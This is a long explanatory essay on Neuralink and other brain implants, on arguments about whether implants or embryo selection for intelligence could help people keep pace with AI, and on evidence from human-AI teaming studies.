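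The result would still be impressive if it holds up, at more than twice the speed of the UC Davis system with about twice the error rate. The comparison may overstate Neuralink's speed advantage if its participant was repeating prompted sentences, because people can say those faster than sentences they have to think up. Neuralink has shared early data from the trial at a conference on ALS. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) contrasts such announcements with the peer-reviewed papers that academic teams publish. Full results could take years, as FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists the trial as running until October 2028, with results due a year later.

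The Brain-to-Text 2025 benchmark makes decoders easier to compare by giving every team the same brain recordings to translate. *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding* (Roth, 2026) reports a single model that translates brain signals directly into sentences and gets 10.33 per cent of words wrong, compared with 11.06 per cent for the best earlier model of that kind. Such tests isolate the quality of the software, but they don't capture how a live user would react to the decoder's mistakes.

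### Giving orders to an AI agent

In late October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant and built eight new functions with him. One connected his implant to an agent that runs on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. When he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, the agent carried it out on his computer. Others let him make phone calls in his synthetic voice and start speaking without pressing a button, because the software now detected when he was trying to talk.

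This is the closest an implant has come to the partnership between people and AI that advocates of merging describe. However, the implant only carried a short instruction in words, which a person who can speak could have given to the same agent aloud, and the agent worked out the steps by itself. The functions were prototypes that one person had tried, and according to CHIP.pl, Neuralink published no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability. Still, being able to delegate a task in one sentence is a large gain for someone who can neither speak nor use their hands.

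Musk wrote the next day that the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Tesla Mag points out that Neuralink has given neither a date nor a figure for this.

### Why the signal fades

An implant has to keep recording for years, but Neuralink's first one had problems within weeks of Arbaugh receiving it in January 2024. Many of its threads slipped out of his brain, leaving only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. The brain shifts slightly with each breath and heartbeat while the implant stays fixed in the skull, which can strain the threads between them. Even a small movement can take an electrode out of range of the neurons it was recording.

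Neuralink's engineers recovered much of the lost performance by making the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons. Arbaugh set his record of 9.51 bits per second with about 15 per cent of his electrodes active. This suggests that moving a cursor needs far fewer electrodes than the implant has, and that adding more may improve cursor control only modestly.

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* explains that, for the second participant, the company tried to reduce the brain's movement during surgery and narrow the gap between the implant and the brain. About 400 of his electrodes, or 39 per cent, worked. Neuralink says that after its changes the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh. That is encouraging, but an improvement on a severe failure could still leave many electrodes not working. The company plans to hold the threads in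 place better and raise the number of electrodes from 1,000 to 3,000. In June 2026, Neuralink reported its first operation in which the threads went straight through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so surgeons did not have to cut it open.

Materials can fail too. Paradromics, a Neuralink competitor, argues that moisture can get into flexible polymer threads like Neuralink's, and that their layers can separate or break. Paradromics has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable because people may want to keep the device for decades and the first N1 is less than three years old. Scar tissue can also form around an electrode and weaken the signal.

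Even when the electrodes stay put, the recorded activity changes from day to day, so a decoder trained on Monday may work less well by Friday. Neuralink's participants used to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company tried to reduce this by training software on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings. Most of this data had no labels showing what the person was trying to do, so the software learned recurring patterns in the activity itself. Some participants then needed only about 10 minutes of calibration a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink also transferred a model from one participant to another, keeping 99 per cent of its learned values unchanged, and that the transferred model did better than the second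 person's existing decoder. If this works for more people, new users might need much less training.

The brain can also stop providing a usable signal. In 2015 doctors in Utrecht placed electrodes on the brain surface of a woman with advanced ALS. For more than three years the implant was her only means of communication, but she began using it less about six years after surgery and stopped using it at home in 2023. Her doctors found no technical fault. Scans showed that her brain tissue was shrinking, and the doctors concluded that the disease had probably made the implant ineffective. Better hardware would not have solved this, although electrodes in a less affected region might have helped.

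### Writing to the brain

An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants have long restored some hearing this way, but they stimulate the nerve that leads from the ear and leave the brain to interpret the signal. The most advanced artificial vision uses implants in the eye. In a trial reported in 2025, surgeons put a small chip called PRIMA under the retinas of people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A year later, 26 of the 32 people examined could see meaningfully better.

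Stimulating the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, but the results are cruder. In 2021 a Spanish team reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years saw points of light when they stimulated her brain through 96 electrodes. Over six months she learned to recognise some letters and simple shapes. Neuralink is developing a visual implant called Blindsight. The FDA granted it a "breakthrough" designation in September 2024, which speeds up review but does not authorise its use. By late October 2026 the company had not announced a date for a human trial.

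Touch is easier to combine with reading brain signals. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh let a paralysed man control a robotic arm through one set of electrodes while another set stimulated the area of his brain that normally receives sensations from the hand. The sensation carried very little information, but it came when he needed it, and he took about half as long to pick up and move objects when he could feel the robot's grip.

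Memory experiments come closest to improving thought itself. In 2018 researchers in the United States recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. They modelled the activity that went with successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus in the same pattern, and reported that performance on memory tests improved by about 35 per cent. Another team stimulated a different region in 25 epilepsy patients, only when a decoder predicted that they were about to forget a word, and recall improved by about 15 per cent. An earlier study of 49 patients found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring area made memory worse, so the timing and place of stimulation seem to matter a lot.

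These experiments helped people remember things they had seen or read normally, but none put a fact or skill into anyone's brain. Engineers would need to know which neurons represent that fact or skill and how they fire, and the pattern would differ between people because it depends on what each person already knows. Vision and touch are easier to work with, since neighbouring points in the visual field or on the skin mostly correspond to neighbouring points in the cortex.

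Writing to the brain is also harder than reading from it because a current activates many neurons around the electrode at once, including some that would never normally fire together. The result is usually a flash or a tingle instead of a detailed picture or a natural sensation. Raising the current activates still more neurons and can damage tissue or cause a seizure. Reading is easier because a decoder can infer a movement from a small sample of neurons and ignore any whose signals it can't decode.

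The electronics are less of an obstacle. In 2021 Neuralink published a chip design that could record from and stimulate through 1,024 electrodes, but its first product, the Telepathy implant, sends information only from the brain to the computer. InfoCity's *Neuralink планирует провести испытания быстрого перевода мыслей человека в текст* (2025) reports that under the company's plan for connecting people to language models, users would send a question through the implant but hear the answer through ordinary wireless earphones.

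In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a rate of more than 200 bits per second for its own implant. The figure comes from recordings in animals and measures how well software could tell which sounds they had heard. The result shows that the electrodes can capture a lot of information, but not that a person could deliberately send information at that speed or receive any in return.

### Has anyone healthy become more capable?

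No published trial has given a healthy person an implant that raised their abilities above normal. Neuralink's participants have severe paralysis or speech loss, and the patients in the memory experiments already needed electrodes for epilepsy. Meta's volunteers were healthy, but they were already typing the sentences that its software tried to reconstruct, so it gave them no new ability. P15's cursor score may be higher than most people's with a mouse, but nobody knows whether a healthy person with the same implant would score higher with it than with a mouse.

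There is some evidence that stimulating the brain from outside the skull can produce modest improvements. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that weak electrical currents through the scalp, applied on four days, improved older adults' recall of word lists for at least a month. Such stimulation changes how the brain processes what it already receives but does not connect it to a computer. Neuralink's president, Dongjin Seo, has said that the company hopes to get permission to put its implant in a healthy person by 2030.

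## Could a brain implant let people keep pace with AI?

A safe, reliable implant from Neuralink or a rival would help a healthy person keep pace with AI only if a slow connection to the computer was holding them back, and only if they had something to add once the connection was fast. There is good evidence that the connection is not the main limit. People still add something to AI's work in some tasks, but the number of those tasks is likely to shrink as AI improves.

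### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards. They count the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, and take the logarithm to base 2. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

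A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second, at about five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. So the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that their fingers are not the only limit on their speed.

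Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to move quickly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, at about 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at about 5 bits per second. Speedcubers spend roughly as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that they don't move much more slowly than they think.

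The senses are far faster. One of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every 100 million that their senses collect. This is partly because the eye handles the whole scene at once, while people make choices one after another. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

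Zheng and Meister apply this to Elon Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. They think he has fallen for an illusion. A person could think or do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are present at once, but they can only happen one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second fits the prediction, though moving a cursor is only one kind of task.

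### What the measure leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* under the title *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, gives a sense of the difference in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He takes 14 major joints or groups of joints, allows each only ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture even this crudely takes

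14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This objection limits what the figure of 10 bits per second describes, but it gives little support to the bandwidth argument. People who want to merge with AI hope to exchange thoughts with it, not the signals that control balance and posture. Sauerbrei himself called the case for the figure "pretty airtight" when applied to conscious tasks.

The figure of 10 bits per second also covers a fairly wide range. Zheng and Meister list rates of about 7 bits per second for expert Tetris, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The counting method can widen the range further. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) gets 190 bits per second for reading by assigning eight bits to each character, as a simple computer file does. At one bit per character, the same reading speed gives only about 24. These differences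 are tiny beside a ratio of 100 million, but they matter for implants. If people can recognise things at 40 bits per second and type at 10, an output several times faster than typing may be possible. Speech already fills much of that gap, at 39 bits per second in one study of 17 languages.

More seriously, all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands or mouth, and calls its size an empirical question. He doubts that it runs thousands of times faster than behaviour. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. One suggested reason is that muscle works at much the same speed in all mammals, so the brain's timing had to match. This evolutionary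 argument makes a very fast inner stream less likely, but nobody has measured the stream directly.

A bit rate also doesn't measure how much thought goes into each choice. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, even if the move decides a world championship. This is a good reason not to treat 10 bits per second as a measure of intelligence, but it further weakens the case for implants, because a faster device for announcing the move would save only about a second out of ten minutes.

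### Reading an hour of AI output

Advocates of merging might reply that the flow of information from computer to person matters more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that implants were unlikely to make healthy people much more intelligent. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A patient with a severe disability may accept those risks, but a healthy person would want a large improvement in return. Bostrom argued that most of what an implant could give them, including internet access, is already available through their eyes and hands.

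Bostrom's main argument is that delivering more data to the brain would not make a person think or learn much faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of the data improved as well. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. Bostrom says that the parts needing improvement include almost all of the brain, so the upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", or human-level AI. Anyone who had built that could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery.

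A rough calculation shows how large the gap in understanding already is. Take a language model that writes 100 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so the model writes 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. Adults silently read non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert that *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* cites. At a round 250 words a minute, one hour of the model's output takes

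4,500 × 60 / 250 = 1,080 minutes

or 18 hours to read. A person who tried to read everything would fall another 17 hours behind with every hour the model ran, and companies run many models at once.

However, this text is a tiny amount of data. With six characters to a word and eight bits to a character, 75 words a second comes to 3,600 bits per second. Bostrom's figure for the retina is almost 3,000 times that. (Zheng and Meister put the upper limit for the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second, because they assume that its fibres fire more often and that each signal carries more information.) A screen could show every word as the model wrote it. The reader spends the 18 hours understanding the words, and an implant that delivered them faster would leave just as much to understand.

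People would have the model summarise its 270,000 words rather than read them all. A 2,500-word summary takes ten minutes to read, but the reader would depend on the model to pick out the 1 per cent that mattered. Even with an implant, the reader would have to check the original to find out what the summary left out.

A faster link would help people who cannot speak or use their hands, for whom the existing link is slow or absent. It could also help someone control a machine that needs constant small corrections, where a delay of a tenth of a second matters. Jiang expects real gains from fewer decoding errors and a shorter path from intention to action, with diminishing returns after that. Healthy people who give instructions in words could get much of the available gain without surgery, by dictating instead of typing. The New York Times reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study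 typed at an average of 51 words a minute, about a third of the 160 or so that is comfortable for a spoken presentation.

### Could an implant carry ideas or do some of the thinking?

The best reply to this case is that an implant might do more than deliver words faster. It might pass a whole idea to a person without their having to read it, or give the brain new processing power to help them understand more. Either would address the limit that Bostrom identified, but advocates have said little about how either would work. Erler and Müller found Musk's reason for merging with AI familiar, but the details of the process "much less clear".

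Passing ideas directly from one brain to another is hard because people's brains differ, which also makes it hard to write a fact into memory. Partly for that reason, Bostrom thought that copying large amounts of information between brains was probably infeasible. In Jiang's example, copying the pattern of activity in a skilled pianist's cortex would not teach someone else to play unless it also suited that person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer. It might be, since facts don't depend on the recipient's body, but the recipient would still have to connect a new fact to what they already believed before they could reason with it.

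A short sentence can also convey a lot, as Jiang points out, because speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. "The Tuesday version was better" might remind two colleagues of weeks of work in a small fraction of the time it would take to explain that work to a stranger. An implant would have to improve on the efficiency of such sentences, and it couldn't supply shared background that the person had never acquired.

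Angle is more hopeful. The brain compresses what the senses collect before it makes a decision, so he suggests that engineers might find an intermediate stage at which a small amount of data could produce a rich experience. His company promotes high-bandwidth implants, and he does not cite an experiment that has achieved this. If it worked, it could make artificial vision or a remote robot's sensations feel much more natural, but it would not necessarily help someone follow a difficult argument. Angle's main defence of fast implants is about experience, since reading a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. This is a good reason to build implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but not a reason to expect implants to help people keep up with AI.

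An implant that reads ideas from the brain would also need a way to tell which ones the person means to express. Jiang notes that the brain may activate a word that is only one of several candidates, or prepare an action and then cancel it. A better implant would detect more of these possible words and actions, but the user would still have to confirm which ones they wanted. Software could save time by predicting the choice, but the more it acted without confirmation, the less the result would count as the user's own contribution.

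The reply is more promising if the implant adds processing power. In Scientific American, Meister says that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller. He calls their inability to do so "a deep mystery". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says in the same article that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit. But nobody knows what causes the limit, so nobody can rule out relieving it with an implant.

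Bostrom also moves too quickly from improving understanding to replacing almost the whole brain. Someone who could hold fifty items in mind, instead of a handful, might follow much longer chains of reasoning with the rest of their brain unchanged. The memory experiments in epilepsy patients suggest that stimulation can at least support one mental function, but nobody has shown how to add a new function or greatly expand an existing one. And as the electronics did more of the thinking, it would be less clear what the biological part was for. That question is easier to study than implants, because people already work with powerful AI through ordinary screens.

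### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess provided the most popular example of people and machines doing better together. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month before, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

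In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had strong machines. The amateurs were skilled at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the programs' recommendations. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method for using a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a computer badly. For years afterwards, writers cited this as evidence that people would continue to have an important role alongside AI.

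The advantage did not last, because chess programs improved so much that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, gives some idea of how much a person can still add. Its international federation allows computer assistance, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. Perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw, which would partly explain these results and leave even a brilliant human partner little to gain. But a player who could reliably improve on the programs should still win more often than this.

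None of these teams needed a connection to the brain. A researcher interviewed for the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* points out that a chess player can ask a computer for good moves without building it into their head. An implant would have delivered the same advice slightly sooner, but the human partner would still have become less valuable.

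### When people and AI do better together

Chess is one game with fixed rules, so it might be a poor guide to other work. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

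They separated two questions that people often confuse. One is whether AI helps a person do better than they would alone. The other is whether the pair does better than whichever of them is better alone, which the authors call synergy. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The standard deviation describes how widely the scores vary, so a g of 0.5 means that the pair did better by half of that amount.

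People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For example, when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, the pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.46. In one bird identification task, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. Where the AI alone beat the people, the pairs did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. On average, pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone when choosing among given options, but better when creating something, such as text or an image. The gain in creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance, and those tasks supplied only about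 a tenth of the comparisons.

A person who works with an accurate AI can make its results worse. Suppose the AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right and the person overrules it in ten. If four of those decisions correct a mistake and six replace a right answer with a wrong one, the pair gets 88 right. The person helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, which becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and less obvious. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant improvement when the AI explained its answers or showed how confident it was, so sending the same explanations through an implant would probably not help either.

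These experiments are a limited guide to today's systems. Nearly all of them used AI much weaker than current models. In most, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision, whereas in a real job each might handle the parts it did best. Stronger AI should make the result worse for people, because it moves more tasks into the group where the AI is better alone, but dividing the work sensibly should improve the result.

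Two trials with doctors illustrate both possibilities. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual resources scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had the doctor and the AI assess each case independently, after which the AI set out where they agreed and differed. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 when they gave their own first, compared with 75 using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90, but its lead over the doctors working with it was not statistically significant. This arrangement helped doctors much more than access to GPT-4 had in the earlier trial, but there was still no sign that they improved on the AI. Written cases also leave out much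 of a doctor's job, since someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record.

### Supervising long tasks

People contribute most when a task is long and success is hard to check. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, still fail at many research tasks that take a few hours. In this kind of work, a person sets the direction, notices when the agent has gone wrong and decides whether the result is good enough.

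Checking takes time, and the person may not notice how much. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster and afterwards believed that it had, by about 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent some of their time writing prompts, waiting and correcting the code. The tools were those of early 2025 and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown may well have disappeared since. Their misjudgement is still relevant, because someone with an implant might also feel faster than they were.

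As agents get better at writing code, reviewing it takes up a larger share of what is left for people. An implant would help with this only if reviewers spent much of their time communicating. Suppose that a person supervises agents that each need a decision every half an hour. Each decision takes three minutes, of which the last ten seconds go on dictating the answer. The person can handle ten agents before running out of time:

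60 minutes / (2 decisions × 3 minutes) = 10 agents

An implant that sent the answer instantly would cut each decision to 2 minutes 50 seconds, so the person could handle between ten and eleven. Software that halved the time it takes to understand each problem would allow nearly twenty. For now, clearer reports, better tests and agents that ask fewer unnecessary questions would help far more than a faster link.

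This also means that people's present usefulness is weak support for merging. They contribute judgement, which they can give through a keyboard. If AI systems acquire the same judgement, a faster connection won't restore the human advantage. An implant would help only if it improved the judgement itself, so the case for merging again depends on implants that might do some of the thinking, which haven't been developed.

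### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, think that trying to keep up with it is hopeless. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare augmented people to horses that engineers had tried to improve with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Their argument goes roughly like this:

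1. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse that matched the fastest racing car.
2. Doing so is much harder than building a fast car, because the machinery has to work with a living animal.
3. The car will therefore come first, even if work on the horse starts two to twenty years earlier.
4. Human augmentation is similarly harder than building AI, so AI will get ahead before augmentation can compete.

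Even granting that merging is possible, the analogy in the first step is a strong argument about timing. AI developers can try thousands of designs and discard the failures, while a failed brain implant can injure someone. A company can replace a model within months, but a trial of an implant takes years, and few people would agree to brain surgery every time the hardware improved. Implants also compete with good existing devices. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already put information from the internet into people's brains, and that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for sending commands back. They add that if scientists began to work out how the brain represents thoughts, AI researchers might be able to use the partial results before anyone built a useful implant.

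The timing argument would fail if AI slowed down enough. A long pause like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, or even several shorter ones, would give implant research more time. Vitalik Buterin's position is therefore consistent with the timing argument, because he wants to slow AI while developing closer links between people and machines. He would have to show that a pause could last as long as the research took, and a year or two seems much too short for a technology that has not yet made any healthy person more capable.

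Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million. On this view, augmentation would fail however early it came, because anything added to a human could also be added to an AI with no human attached. The horse-and-car analogy cannot establish this, because it compares the two on speed alone, where the animal is eventually just extra weight. The claim about people needs separate evidence that they contribute nothing an AI lacks. Chess supports it for one narrow task. The meta-analysis supports it for tasks where the AI is already better alone, but is evidence against it for tasks where people are better alone. So the claim is not true of all work today, though it would become true if AI overtook people in judgement as well.

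The comparison also leaves out the riders, who still chose where to go after cars replaced horses. If people are more like riders than horses, they can direct what AI does without an implant, even if AI is far faster than they are. But a car cannot choose destinations, and developers are trying to give AI systems that kind of ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to become more intelligent, hoping they could help find a way out of the danger without having to match a superintelligence. Trent McConaghy is more ambitious. The essay he discussed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)* presents implants as a "pragmatic path to compete" with a superintelligence. A very capable AI could solve problems in neuroscience that people have not been able to, and design implants that expand the mind. But merging would then become possible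 after AI had already moved ahead, and people would get the implants only if the AI, or whoever controlled it, chose to provide them.

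## Could people be made more intelligent before advanced AI arrives?

Biological enhancement has a narrower aim than merging with AI, because its supporters don't need people to think as fast as AI. They want some people to become able enough to solve problems that today's researchers haven't, above all alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend or what is good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement for this reason, although they don't expect it to let people keep up with AI.

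Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI development first. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that more breakthroughs might make it impossible to stop people from building a superintelligence, so governments would ban research as well as large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect monitoring of the ban to last forever, so humanity would need another way out of the danger before the monitoring broke down. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they call augmentation the most promising way out they know of, though they want work on several others too. They also say that augmentation is no substitute for the halt.

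Yudkowsky and Soares think smarter people would be safer to create than smarter machines. A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound human might have very different motives. Vinge was less confident about amplified humans, but he had much larger changes in mind. The plan's weaker point is its assumption that alignment researchers are held back mainly by a lack of ability. If they mainly need experiments on powerful AI systems, a halt would prevent smarter researchers from running those experiments too.

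### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that parents can already buy. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies that offer it in some form: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA at many points where people commonly differ. Thousands of these differences, called variants, have tiny associations with intelligence. A polygenic score adds them up:

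score = sum over all variants of (weight × number of copies the embryo carries)

Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. On average, this raises the child's IQ by

expected gain = selection intensity × accuracy × standard deviation among sibling embryos

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group typically lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for the best of five embryos and 1.54 for the best of ten. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the embryos' true genetic potential, so a perfect predictor has an accuracy of 1. The last term measures how much that potential varies among siblings, who differ because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population,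 but Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used 7.5 for the genetic differences among siblings. With a perfect predictor and ten embryos, the gain over picking one at random is

1.54 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results, says the figures come from a simulation of 10 million couples.

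No perfect predictor exists. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ. To use that figure in the formula, one has to compare it with the share that genes explain altogether. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the population, so a standard deviation of 7.5 among them implies that genes explain 2 × 7.5² / 15², or half, of the variation in IQ. The accuracy is then √(0.043 / 0.5), or 0.293, and the gain is

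1.54 × 0.293 × 7.5 ≈ 3.4 IQ points

Karavani and colleagues also simulated embryos from the genomes of real adults and found a slightly smaller gain, about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number in an IVF cycle.

### Newer scores and company claims

A score that works among strangers may work less well among embryos from the same parents. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up signs of a well-off family or ethnic group, which siblings share. Companies therefore need to test whether their scores predict differences between siblings.

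Researchers at a company with a commercial score for intelligence have done this. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the score predicted results on a short reasoning test with an accuracy equivalent to a correlation of 0.36. The test takes only a few minutes, and a person's result can vary considerably from day to day, so the researchers corrected for its unreliability. After they added a smaller American sample, the corrected figure was about 0.45. Dividing by √0.5, as before, gives an accuracy of 0.63 and a gain of about 7.3 points from choosing among ten embryos.

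The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is much more sceptical. It cites a large study of siblings to argue that even the best possible score of this kind would explain only 14 per cent of the variation in IQ, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because before correcting for imperfect tests, the company's score explains about 13 per cent of the variation and gives a gain of 5.8 points. The 14 per cent limit also came from imperfect tests, so the same kind of correction would raise it. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. However, the company has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check its accuracy.

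The number of embryos matters as much as the score. The table gives the average gain in IQ points from the formula.

| Embryos | 2019 score (accuracy 0.29) | Company's score (0.63) | Perfect predictor (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

In 2024 the Guardian reported that a start-up called Heliospect Genomics was offering clients a gain of more than six IQ points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. A gain of six points is plausible with a good score, but very few couples have anything like 100 embryos.

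Most couples would also gain less than the table suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. Using a 2016 score, selecting from ten embryos would in theory add about 3 points, but the expected gain for the patients was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A better score would raise those figures, but parents would still often have to use their second or third choice.

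The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one example from Karavani and colleagues, selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to about 106, but the child's actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average. The company's score was only 66 per cent as strong in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* says that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. The company's researchers found no sign of more autistic traits in American children with high scores.

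All these estimates come from people who were not selected as embryos. The first baby selected using several polygenic scores was born in mid-2020, so nobody has been able to compare predictions with adult results. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because its long-term effects on children's health are unknown.

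Small average gains could still produce many more exceptional researchers. About 13 people in 10,000 have an IQ above 145. If 10,000 couples of average intelligence each used the company's score to choose the best of ten embryos, and no embryos were lost, about 50 of their children would have an IQ above 145 under the same model. That is nearly four times as many, but only 37 more people, few of whom would choose to work on AI.

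### Repeating the selection

The benefit of testing more embryos soon levels off. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 10.5 IQ points from 100 embryos and only 11.5 from 200, and concludes that parents would need a better technique for very large gains.

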